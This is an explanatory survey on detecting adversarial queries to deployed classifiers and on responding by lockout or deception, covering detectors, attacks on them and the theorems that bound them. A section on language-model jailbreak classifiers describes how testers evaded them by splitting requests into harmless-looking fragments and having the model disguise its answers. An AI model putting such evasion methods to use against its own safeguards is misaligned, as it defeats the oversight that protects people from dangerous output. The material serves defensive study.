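# Detecting adversarial queries and locking out or deceiving the people who send them

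## Deployed classifiers, the people who probe them, and the possible replies

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Most classifiers are now built with machine learning. Developers give a training algorithm many examples labelled with the right class, and the algorithm adjusts the model until its answers mostly match the labels. A deployed classifier is one that is in use, and the people who use it see only its answers. Spam filters, malware scanners and the systems that screen pictures on social networks are all deployed classifiers. Anyone who sends inputs to one is a querier. Most queriers are honest, but some want to get something past the classifier, corrupt it or copy it, and the operator has to decide how to recognise them and how to respond.

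A website where users post pictures can send every upload to an image filter hosted by another company, which marks it as allowed or forbidden. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, tested three commercial filters: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. OpenAI's service returns an overall yes-or-no verdict, plus a verdict and a confidence score for each category of harm. Amazon's returns named labels with confidence scores, and Google's grades five categories on a scale from very unlikely to very likely. To compare the three, the researchers had to convert the Amazon and Google outputs into yes-or-no verdicts. They counted a picture as unsafe if Amazon returned any label, or if Google rated a relevant category as likely or very likely. A website that buys either service has to make a similar choice.

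### Boundaries, errors and adversarial examples

The operator makes this choice by setting a threshold t. Let s(x) be the filter's score for an image x, which is higher for more suspicious images. The filter f forbids x when s(x) ≥ t and allows it otherwise. Images that score exactly t lie on the decision boundary. A false positive is a harmless image that the filter forbids, and a false negative is an image that it should forbid but allows. Raising t produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse, so reducing both requires a better model.

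These definitions cover ordinary mistakes. An adversarial input is one that somebody has made in order to cause a mistake. The best-studied special case is the adversarial example, which starts from a normal image x whose correct class is y and changes it slightly into x′, so that

d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

Here d measures the distance between the two images, for instance as the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is the largest distance the definition allows. If ε is small enough, the two images look the same to a person even though the filter classifies them differently.

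Within the limit ε, the best strategy for somebody trying to get a picture through a filter is the change that makes the filter most confident in the wrong answer, because it leaves a margin for error. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, calls it a misconception to read the definition as a search for the smallest possible change. It traces the misconception to researchers around 2014 who looked for minimal changes because they wanted to know how stable image-recognition networks were.

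Attackers also don't have to keep their changes within a small ε. Alecci and colleagues applied simple, visible edits to 1,000 pornographic images and counted how many went from unsafe to safe. They started only from images that the service had first marked unsafe, so the figures measure how stable the verdicts were, not whether they were right. One edit, applied identically to every image and made without any knowledge of the models, reversed about 44 per cent of Amazon's verdicts, 8 per cent of OpenAI's and 6 per cent of Google's. Other fixed edits had much less effect. The researchers conclude that nobody should use such a service as the only barrier. Subtler changes work against commercial products as well. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that two commercial filters for explicit images stopped flagging a picture after a calculated perturbation.

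### What a querier can see

How hard it is to find an adversarial input depends on what the attacker can observe. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls an attack "white-box" when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's internal parameters. Such an attacker can calculate which pixel to change, and how, to move the score fastest. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker can do little more than send inputs and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the model's general design but not its parameters.

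Outsiders usually have only query access to a hosted filter, and they learn more from each query if the filter returns scores. An edit that lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.91 doesn't change the verdict, but the attacker can see that it helped. If the filter returns only labels, the same two queries both return "forbidden" and the attacker learns almost nothing. Small edits change the label only near the decision boundary, so label-only attacks tend to concentrate their queries there. This makes them slower but still practical. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Because inputs that fool one model often fool another, an attacker can also practise on a substitute model and send only the finished input to the target. The target's operator then sees very few queries, or just one.

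Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows what task the classifier performs, and therefore roughly what data its developers trained it on; with images, the attacker also knows that the inputs are pixels.

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account of abuse prevention at Google, advised operators to give minimal feedback, delay it, and avoid returning confidence values. But the services that Alecci and colleagues tested in 2026 return scores or grades, which customers can use to set thresholds. Someone who uploads a picture to our website sees only whether it appears. If the site relies on a publicly available service, though, the uploader can sign up for that service and read the scores directly.

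### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the classifier unchanged and looks for a version of the forbidden picture that it will allow. Real cases are often crude. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords) that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made with basic image editing and with no sign of the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. The face-recognition company ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks. A defence that recognises only mathematically optimised inputs would miss many of these attempts.

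Poisoning attacks corrupt a classifier's training data. Operators retrain their classifiers partly on new material from users, such as uploads, complaints and appeals, and someone who controls enough of it can shift the classifier's decision boundary. Bursztein describes at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported masses of spam as legitimate mail. Vassilev and colleagues describe two other cases. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, and the company withdrew it within a day. In the other case, attackers submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family to the virus-sharing service VirusTotal so that scanners would misclassify it. All these systems continually took in new data. Operators can prevent such attacks by never retraining a filter on user submissions, but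 the filter then falls behind as content changes.

In extraction, or model stealing, a querier tries to copy the classifier. Sending many images and keeping the answers produces a labelled training set, on which the querier can train the copy. When the target is a language model, this is called distillation. Even an inexact copy may serve as a free substitute for a paid service, and Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often a step towards something else. With a good copy on their own computer, attackers can use full knowledge of its parameters to work out an evasion before they query the original again. A large and varied stream of queries may therefore be the early stage of an evasion attempt.

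### The framework of 2006

The standard way of sorting these attacks comes from *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, in which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) asked what an adversary could do to the learning component of a system that watches a computer network for intrusions. They divide attacks mainly by influence. "Causative" attacks alter the training process through the training data, while "exploratory" attacks leave training alone and try to discover something about the classifier by probing it or through offline analysis. A second division separates attacks on integrity, which let harmful inputs through, from attacks on availability, which cause so many errors that the system becomes useless. Together, the two divisions give four kinds of attack on the image filter.

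| | Integrity: harmful images pass | Availability: honest users lose the service |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative: alters training** | Mislabelled submissions teach the filter to allow a kind of forbidden image | Submissions teach the filter to forbid a competitor's product photographs |
| **Exploratory: leaves training alone** | A user searches for a version of a forbidden image that the filter allows | A user makes an honest account look like the source of an attack, and the site blocks it |

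A third division separates attacks on one chosen input from attacks where any success will do, which doubles the number of cases to eight. Poisoning is causative and evasion is exploratory. The scheme has no separate category for extraction, in which the attacker wants the model itself. Later authors, among them Biggio and Roli, added privacy as a third kind of violation to cover it.

The same paper already lists most of the replies that operators consider today, starting with detection. To catch poisoning, Barreno and colleagues propose a test set of known intrusions and variants of them. If a freshly trained classifier misses a disproportionate number, somebody may have tampered with the training data. To catch probing, they propose running a separate clustering program over the inputs and watching for a large cluster suddenly appearing near the decision boundary. This is an early version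 of detection from query histories. They claim it only for naive attacks, and compare it with the detection of port scans (systematic checks for open entrances to a computer), which had by then become an arms race.

Their second reply is to ignore suspect data. They argue that as the adversary's control over the data grows, the learner does best to disregard whatever may be tainted, because the adversary can exploit misplaced trust. But it is hard to know how much control the adversary has. The game-theoretic work they cite typically assumes that every player knows how far the others can manipulate the data, and an operator with anonymous users doesn't know this.

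The third reply, which they call disinformation, is to alter what the adversary sees. A person who probes a filter is also a learner, who infers the boundary from a series of examples, so false answers mislead the attacker in the way that poisoned data mislead a classifier. Barreno and colleagues note this reversal of roles. They also describe a more selective version, a honeypot, in which the defender leads the adversary to believe that one particular intrusion goes unrecognised, then watches for a rise in its use. On our website, the filter would seem to miss one kind of forbidden picture, and anyone who began to exploit that apparent gap would reveal themselves.

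The authors introduce their defences as "speculative work", leave their practical value to future research, and report no experiment on any of the three replies. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) tested one way of excluding harmful training data on a spam filter, but still called their work on defences tentative. They said only that misleading an attacker with false answers may be possible in some settings. They also warned that changes that make a classifier more robust against the worst attacks will usually make it less accurate on average.

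### The flag and the response

The 2010 article also distinguishes two kinds of security system. An intrusion detection system identifies an attack, while an intrusion prevention system detects the attempt and then acts to stop it. Every defence of a deployed classifier has the same two parts, a flag and a response. The flag is the operator's decision to treat a query or an account as suspect. It is separate from the filter's own verdict, since the filter may block a picture from an honest user and may allow one from a flagged account. The operator can respond by locking the querier out (refusing, slowing, restricting or banning them), by keeping their submissions out of the training data, or by deceiving them, either through spoofing (giving a false answer as if it were real) or with a decoy such as the honeypot.

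A website can detect an attack accurately and still respond badly. Suppose the website correctly identifies an account that is mapping the filter's boundary, and immediately bans it with a notice naming the upload that gave it away. The attacker now knows what the detector reacts to and can open another account. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that a prober can learn even from a bare "Request denied". If the website had only withheld the account's pictures from the next round of training, the attacker would have learned nothing from the response, but could have kept probing.

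Any response to flagged queries will affect some honest users, because detectors make mistakes. A detector's false positive rate is the share of honest queries that it flags. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a site with a million honest uploads a day flags a thousand of them. Some of those will come from people who behave much like attackers. For example, a photographer whose beach picture was wrongly blocked may crop it, brighten it and try again several times. The harm depends on the response. Leaving one picture out of the training set does the photographer no harm, but a ban takes away their account. A false answer may be worse than a refusal, because the photographer has no reason to doubt it or to appeal.

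Attackers can also produce such errors on purpose. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues gave a hypothetical example: if a system blocks every machine that appears to launch intrusions, an adversary can get a legitimate machine blocked by sending intrusions that seem to come from it. In 2018, Bursztein described a similar tactic he had seen in practice. In "countless cases", attackers artificially promoted other people's legitimate content, either to cover their own tracks or to get innocent users penalised.

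## Flagging a single input as adversarial

A stateless detector judges each picture using only the picture itself and the classifier's calculations on it. It keeps no record of who sent the picture or what else they sent. If the picture looks suspicious, the system outputs ⊥ (reject) instead of "allowed" or "forbidden". An ordinary classifier, f_clf, assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes. Adding a detector gives f_det, which can also output ⊥. The operator still has to choose how to respond when an input is flagged.

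Detecting an adversarial input seems easier than classifying it correctly. A robust classifier has to work out what an altered picture originally showed, whereas a detector only has to tell that somebody has altered it. Many researchers turned to detection around 2017 for this reason, after most attempts to make neural networks classify adversarial examples correctly had failed. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) points out that detection may also let an operator identify malicious clients before they succeed, by recognising their failed attempts.

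### How the detectors work

The most direct method is for developers to attack their own classifier, label the altered images "adversarial" and the originals "natural", and train a second network to tell them apart. Grosse and colleagues instead added a class for adversarial examples to the classifier itself. Metzen and colleagues attached the second network to the classifier's inner layers, so it works from intermediate calculations rather than pixels. Such detectors learn from whichever attacks their developers chose. In *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, a survey of defences, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) report that one such detector caught the attacks it was trained on but did badly against an unknown strategy.

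A statistical test needs no examples of attacks. The developers measure what normal images look like and flag any input that is too unusual. Feinman and colleagues measured images in the network's last hidden layer, which represents each image as a list of numbers that reflects its content. When the classifier assigns a new image to a class, their detector compares the image's list with the lists for the training images of that class. An image close to many of them gets a high likelihood score, and one that scores below a threshold is flagged as adversarial.

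Feature squeezing, the method of Xu and colleagues, checks whether a prediction survives a small transformation. A classifier that recognises a photograph of a beach should still recognise it after a little blurring. An adversarial example often depends on exact pixel values, and blurring can undo it. The detector therefore runs the classifier on the original picture x and on a simplified copy x_sq, and adds up the differences between the two predictions:

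score(x) = ‖g(x) − g(x_sq)‖₁

Here g(x) is the list of probabilities that the classifier assigns to the classes. The score runs from 0, when the two predictions are identical, to 2, when the classifier is certain of a different class each time. Suppose our image filter gives a picture a 90 per cent probability of being allowed and its simplified copy 20 per cent. The probabilities of "allowed" and "forbidden" each differ by 0.7, so the score is 1.4, and the system answers ⊥ if that exceeds its threshold.

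Xu and colleagues simplified pictures by using fewer colour levels, replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and averaging similar patches from different parts of the image. These "squeezers" undo different attacks, so the detector applies several and keeps the highest score. They set the threshold so that no more than 5 per cent of the normal images in a training sample exceeded it. In tests with attacks that took no account of the defence, the detector caught 98 per cent of the successful adversarial examples on MNIST (handwritten digits), 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 86 per cent on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs).

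On fresh normal images the false positive rates were 4, 5 and 8 per cent respectively. At 5 per cent, a site with a million honest uploads a day would reject 50,000 of them. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught only 21 per cent of the examples made with the fast gradient sign method, one of the earliest and simplest attacks, which is below its average. Xu and colleagues suspect that their squeezers remove small changes well but larger ones badly.

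The researchers also tested an attacker who knows about the squeezers and looks for a picture that fools the classifier while keeping the score low. On the handwritten digits, this attacker succeeded 68 per cent of the time with no limit on changes to the image, although many of the results were unrecognisable. With a usual limit on the change to each pixel, the success rate fell to 1 per cent. Adding randomness to one squeezer cut the success rate without a limit from 68 to 17 per cent, but an attacker who prepared for several settings at once raised it to about 47 per cent. The researchers did not run these tests on colour photographs. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later reported that stronger settings of existing attacks got past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

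### Attackers who know about the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already shown that detection depends heavily on what the attacker knows. They tested ten detectors from seven recent papers, including those by Grosse et al., Metzen et al. and Feinman et al., on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They had to write the code for seven of the ten themselves because the original researchers had not released any.

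Carlini and Wagner tested each detector against up to three attackers. A zero-knowledge attacker targets the classifier and doesn't know that a detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker has white-box access to both the classifier and the detector, and searches for an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but not its parameters or exact training data, and so has to develop the attack on a substitute. They measured robustness by the average size of the change an attacker needed, so a useful detector would force attackers to make larger and more visible changes.

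All ten detectors failed against the perfect-knowledge attacker. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. The detector with the extra class, a typical example, caught 98.5 per cent of the digits altered by the zero-knowledge attacker, but the perfect-knowledge attacker got past it every time, with changes only 10 per cent larger than those needed to fool the unprotected classifier. The limited-knowledge attacker succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

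The detectors did well in their original tests partly because the attacks were weak. The detector of Metzen and colleagues recognised 99 per cent of the examples made with two simple methods. Carlini and Wagner then used a stronger attack that still took no account of the detector. The best version of the detector they could train caught 81 per cent of these examples and wrongly flagged 28 per cent of normal images. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attacker unaware of them.

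Other results depended on peculiarities of the data. Hendrycks and Gimpel split images into statistical components and found that adversarial digits use the least important components far more than natural digits do. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the blank margins of the MNIST images, where pixels are almost always zero but existing attacks had changed them. The difference disappears if an attacker leaves the margins alone, and there was no detectable difference on CIFAR-10. The likelihood test of Feinman and colleagues also failed on CIFAR-10, where 80 per cent of the adversarial examples scored as more typical of their class than the original images did.

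More generally, tests on unaware attackers mislead because an attack program produces only a few of the many adversarial examples near a picture. A detector that learns to recognise those few may have learned only patterns specific to that program, and an attacker who knows this can look for other examples. Carlini and Wagner found no property that separates adversarial examples in general from natural images.

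Even a test with an informed attacker can mislead if the attack is weak. Another detector by Feinman and colleagues runs the classifier many times with random parts of the network switched off, and flags an input if the answers vary too much. It caught 60 per cent of the examples from the first attack that Carlini and Wagner designed against it. After they redesigned the attack, it succeeded 98 per cent of the time. This detector still held up best. On CIFAR-10, attackers had to make changes about five times as large to evade it, although a person still couldn't see them.

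Miller and colleagues object to treating the perfect-knowledge attacker as the standard. They accept that an attacker may know everything about the classifier, but think it less plausible that the attacker also knows every detail of the detector. They add that a stronger attack may be easier to detect, because it changes the input more. The objection is somewhat persuasive for a hosted filter, whose users can't see what runs behind it. But the limited-knowledge attackers needed only to know the type of detector and have similar training data. Secrecy therefore helps only while attackers can't guess which type the operator has chosen.

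### Why a good detector implies a good classifier

Breaking ten detectors doesn't prove that an eleventh will fail, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that anyone who builds a robust detector has also, in principle, built a robust classifier. Robust classifiers have been very hard to build, so claims of robust detection deserve as much suspicion as claims of robust classification.

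The theorem compares two error rates. As before, x is a normal input and y its correct class; x̂ stands for any altered version of x. The robust risk of an ordinary classifier at distance ε is the share of normal inputs near which some alteration succeeds:

R_adv^ε(f_clf) = Pr[ some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε has f_clf(x̂) ≠ y ]

For a classifier that may also reject, the robust risk with detection is

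R_adv-det^ε(f_det) = Pr[ f_det(x) ≠ y, or some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε has f_det(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} ]

The system may answer ⊥ to an altered picture without penalty, but it must classify the unaltered picture correctly. Without that condition, a system that rejected everything would score perfectly.

Now suppose that f_det makes errors on a share α of unaltered inputs and has a robust risk with detection of β at distance ε. The theorem states that one can construct an ordinary classifier f_clf with an error rate of at most α on unaltered inputs and a robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. The construction handles an input x̂ as follows:

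1. Run f_det on x̂. If it returns a class, return that class.
2. If it returns ⊥, search all the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f_det does not reject. Call it x′ and return its class.
3. If there is no such input, return a class at random.

On unaltered inputs, f_clf returns the same class as f_det whenever f_det returns one, so it makes no additional errors. For altered inputs, suppose f_clf misclassifies some x̂ that lies within ε/2 of the normal input x. The wrong class could have come from any of the three steps.

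If it came from step 1, f_det itself gave a wrong class to an input within ε/2 of x, and so within ε. If it came from step 2, f_det gave a wrong class to x′. The triangle inequality (a direct route is never longer than a detour) then gives

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so f_det again failed within distance ε of x. If the class came from step 3, f_det rejected everything within ε/2 of x̂. That includes x itself, and rejecting an unaltered input counts as a failure. Every normal input on which f_clf fails at distance ε/2 is therefore one on which f_det fails at distance ε. The share of such inputs can't exceed β, which completes the proof.

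A simple example with ε = 1 illustrates the argument. Each picture is a number, with an allowed picture at 0 and a forbidden one at 1.2. A detector returns "allowed" below 0.1, "forbidden" from 1.1 upwards, and ⊥ in between. It is robust at distance 1 because an attacker who moves the forbidden picture by up to 1, to anywhere from 0.2 to 2.2, gets either "forbidden" or ⊥, and one who moves the allowed picture by up to 1 gets either "allowed" or ⊥.

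The constructed classifier must give the right answer after moves of up to 0.5. If the attacker moves the forbidden picture from 1.2 to 0.7, the detector rejects it, and the classifier searches between 0.2 and 1.2. The only accepted inputs in that range lie between 1.1 and 1.2 and are forbidden, so the classifier gives the right answer. If the attacker moves the picture by 0.8 instead, to 0.4, the classifier searches between −0.1 and 0.9. The only accepted inputs there are allowed ones, so it wrongly classifies the picture as allowed. The detector still rejects the picture at 0.4. On this line, the option to reject doubles the distance that the system can withstand.

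Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier with robust risk β at distance ε/2 yields a detector whose error rate on unaltered inputs and robust risk with detection at distance ε are both at most β. The new detector rejects an input x̂ if the original classifier gives any point within ε/2 of it a different class, and otherwise returns x̂'s class. Suppose it wrongly accepts an x̂ within ε of x. Then the classifier gives every point within ε/2 of x̂ the same wrong class, including the midpoint between x̂ and x. That midpoint is within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust at x. On the line, a classifier that forbids everything from 0.6 upwards yields the detector described above. However, the new detector rejects or misclassifies normal inputs on which the classifier was accurate but not robust.

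### What the published detectors claimed

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For each one, he compared the claimed robust accuracy with detection at distance ε, or a cautious estimate of it from the reported error rates, with the accuracy of the best robust classifiers of the time at distance ε/2. In 12 of the 14 cases, the detector's figures implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed accuracy of 75 per cent at a distance of 2.9, while the best classifier had 30 per cent at half that distance. Feature squeezing was also among the 12. Its results implied a classifier with 67 per cent robust accuracy on ImageNet, when the best actual figure was 54 per cent. A detector for handwritten digits was reported to be robust at a distance larger than the average gap between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, which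 would let an attacker replace one digit with another.

Tramèr thinks the developers of these detectors are more likely to have overstated their results than to have made a breakthrough in robust classification without mentioning it. Most had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of them. Detectors and classifiers with mathematically guaranteed robustness fit the theorem much better. On CIFAR-10, a guaranteed detector reached 37 per cent at one distance, and a guaranteed classifier reached 39 per cent at half that distance.

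The theorem doesn't rule out a good detector, because the classifier it constructs is impractical. Step 2 requires a search through all the pictures near x̂, which is intractable when the detector is a neural network. Somebody could therefore build a fast detector without being able to build a fast classifier. Tramèr answers that the main obstacle to robust classifiers seems to be a shortage of training data rather than computing power, and that his construction needs no additional data. But he says he doesn't know whether unlimited computing power would make robust classification easier. The comparison with 14 detectors is good evidence, but not proof, that many of the claims were wrong.

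The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Some attacks place a patch on part of the picture, and researchers usually measure its size by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, which doesn't obey the inequality. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar result holds for patch attacks. Most of the visible edits that Alecci and colleagues used to reverse many of Amazon's verdicts in 2026 would fall outside any small ε. A newly taken forbidden photograph is also a difficulty, because it has no harmless original from which to measure a change.

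Finally, f_det receives one input at a time. The robust risk counts an input as a failure if any successful alteration exists within ε, however many queries an attacker needs to find it. An operator who also looks at earlier queries might notice the search before it succeeds, and the theorem doesn't apply to such a defence.

### Abstaining when any input is possible

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a different kind of guarantee, which holds even when an attacker can submit any input at all. Its examples include filters for explicit images, which spammers evade with conspicuous distortions. No classifier can be reliable against such an attacker if it has to answer every time, because an attacker who finds a single mistake can submit the same image over and over. The system must therefore be able to abstain, which means outputting ⊥.

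The method also needs to see many inputs together. In this setting, the developers train an ordinary classifier h on n labelled examples. The attacker studies h, then takes a new batch of n normal inputs and replaces any number of them. The system receives the whole altered batch, without labels, before it decides what to reject. On our website, the batch could be the day's uploads, reviewed each night.

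Their algorithm, Rejectron, looks for a second classifier of the same family that agrees with h on the training examples but often disagrees with it on the new batch. The training data isn't enough to determine which classifier is right where they disagree, so Rejectron rejects those inputs and repeats the search until no such classifier remains. At that point, h makes few mistakes on the accepted inputs. If it made many, the correct rule would be another such classifier, because it belongs to the family and agrees with h on every training example. Rejectron rejects few inputs from honest users, because it never rejects a training example and unaltered new inputs come from the same source.

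The guarantee covers both kinds of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the batch that the system accepts and misclassifies, and the share that consists of wrongly rejected honest inputs, are each at most

ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

Here ε* is an error rate, not a distance, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns a family of classifiers can fit. For a very simple family with d = 10 and a million examples in each set, ε* is about 2 per cent. Large neural networks have a much higher d and would need far more data for the same guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case, because the combined rate of errors and rejections can't fall faster than √(d/n).

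The result also assumes that some classifier in the family is always right and that the definition of a forbidden picture doesn't change. If the best classifier in the family is wrong on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η. If η is 1 per cent, the combined rate could be of the order of 10 per cent.

The two theorems are compatible because they concern different defenders. Tramèr considered a system that judges one input at a time and faces limited changes. Being able to reject inputs lets that system withstand changes at most twice as large. Goldwasser and colleagues put no limit on the changes but let the system examine a whole batch. In their examples, the batch matters because a dense cluster of new pictures may be suspicious even though each picture looks normal. Because Rejectron relies on the batch, it isn't strictly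 a stateless detector.

### Screening for forbidden content around language models

Operators of language models also use single-input classifiers to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes safeguards against jailbreaks designed by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. One classifier screens the user's prompt and another screens the model's answer. Both classifiers are language models.

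The developers begin with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, for instance, it permits explanations of school chemistry and restricts help with obtaining controlled chemicals. A language model writes example prompts and answers for each category. The developers then make more examples by translating, rephrasing and disguising these, and train the classifiers on the result. After every token (a word or part of a word), the answer classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

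Sharma and colleagues tested two systems. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first, a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a successful report. Participants submitted 113 reports and, by the researchers' estimate, spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. No report showed a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of a model without safeguards. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic to Claude, which made it unusable as a product.

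For the second system, the researchers expanded the list of harmless content and recalibrated the thresholds. They tested it on 5,681 automatically generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, made with techniques excluded from the training data. The model blocked 95 per cent of them with the classifiers and 14 per cent without. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, with a larger increase on chemistry questions, and they increased the computation required by 23.7 per cent. The jailbreak attempts were a fixed set, and although some targeted models with such classifiers, nobody adapted them to the new system's responses during the test.

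Testers who adapted their attacks to the classifiers got past them. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had testers attack their own version of the 2025 design. The testers found four universal jailbreaks, each taking 27 hours on average. Some attacks split a forbidden request into fragments that looked harmless to the prompt classifier. Others made the model disguise its answer so that the answer classifier could not recognise it without seeing the question. Disguising answers can make them much less accurate. Two attacks of this general type reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 32 and 49 per cent. The gap between those two results worries the researchers, who expect attackers to find versions that reduce accuracy less.

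Their remedy is an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in it over 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in the older pair of classifiers over 695,000. They counted a weakness as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The improvement is based on small numbers, since at the older rate testers would have found about four serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries. The exchange classifier also used about 50 per cent more compute than the older pair.

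To save compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a lighter classifier in front of it. The lighter classifier checks everything and passes about a tenth of the traffic to the better one. It can raise many false alarms, because a flag at this stage leads only to a second check. This version had 5 serious weaknesses in 569,000 queries, where about 11 would be expected at the old rate. No participant in the reward programme found a jailbreak that got answers to every question in detail similar to an unprotected model's. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

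In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the language model has already calculated while producing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. If the probe raises a flag, the system combines its score with that of a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran this version silently on real traffic, where it flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges and used less than a fortieth of the computation of their first exchange classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found no jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. All these figures come from the company that makes the product. Experts succeeded against the previous version, which is a reason to treat the result of these attacks as a measure of effort rather than proof of safety.

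Screening for forbidden content differs from detecting small perturbations. A perturbation detector should flag an altered photograph of a beach, but a content classifier should pass it because beaches are harmless. The classifier should also stop a plainly worded request for help with a weapon. Its correct answer depends on written rules about meaning and doesn't require an original x or a distance ε, so Tramèr's comparison of detectors and classifiers doesn't directly limit how well it can work.

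An attacker can defeat an image filter with one wrong label, but someone who wants dangerous instructions from a language model needs detailed and correct answers to a whole series of questions. Any disguise must leave the request intelligible to the model, and the operator gets another chance to recognise the forbidden content in the answer. The safeguard is still a classifier, however, and a successful jailbreak is an adversarial input to both the classifier and the model. Finding one can take many attempts. Testers sent about 114,000 queries for each serious weakness they found in the two-stage system, and its classifiers judged every exchange separately.

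## Recognising an attack from a sequence of queries

A stateful detector keeps a record of earlier queries and compares each new query with it, looking for signs that someone is searching for an adversarial input. A detector that judges each picture alone can't see these signs, because it treats a repeated attempt the same as a first one. The stateful detector may flag the attack before the search succeeds.

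### Why attack queries resemble one another

An attacker with only query access has to find out by trial which changes to a picture help fool the classifier. Attack programs usually send many slightly different versions of the picture and compare the answers. Some estimate the best direction of change from a cluster of nearby pictures, change the picture slightly in that direction, and repeat. Others begin at the decision boundary and follow it in small steps towards the picture the attacker wants to disguise.

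*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) examined three attacks on an ImageNet classifier and found that consecutive queries were, on average, between 20 and 380 times closer together than randomly chosen pairs of ordinary photographs. The paper calls this similarity an invariant of such attacks, since the finished adversarial example has to lie within ε of the original picture. But that limit applies only to the finished picture, so attackers can spread their earlier queries more widely if they accept learning less from each one.

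Researchers working on digital watermarks had already met the same problem. A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies a copyrighted work, such as a picture or a song. An attacker with access to a detector, such as a media player that checks for the pattern, can alter a file little by little until the detector no longer finds the watermark. In *Fraternal Twins*, Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) pointed out that this is formally the same task as evading a classifier, because in both cases the attacker looks for the smallest change that carries an input across a boundary. The two fields had developed similar attacks and defences without noticing each other's work. Watermarking researchers already had defences that keep a history of queries, and Quiring and colleagues reported that these could also hinder model extraction.

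### Measuring similarity within an account

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built what they believed to be the first detector that uses query histories against adversarial examples. They consider a hosted service whose customers need an account and see only labels. The service compares each new query with the account's recent ones. If the detector raises a flag, the service cancels the account, either at once or after a random delay. Attackers can open new accounts, but the researchers assume that each one requires a resource such as a valid phone number or credit card. They therefore judge the defence by how many flags an attacker raises before succeeding, since each flag would lose the attacker an account.

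Comparing pixels directly would make evasion easy, because a slight shift or rotation changes most of a picture's pixels. The detector instead passes each query through a neural network called a similarity encoder, E, which turns the picture into a list of 256 numbers. The researchers trained the encoder on two kinds of pair: a picture with an altered copy of itself (encodings e₁ and e₂), and two different pictures (encodings e₃ and e₄). Training minimised

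L = ‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, 10 − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

The first term shrinks as the copy and the original get closer together. The second becomes zero once the unrelated pictures are at least √10 (about 3.2) apart.

For a new query q, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account, q₁ to q₅₀, and averages their distances:

D(q) = (1/50) · (‖E(q) − E(q₁)‖ + … + ‖E(q) − E(q₅₀)‖)

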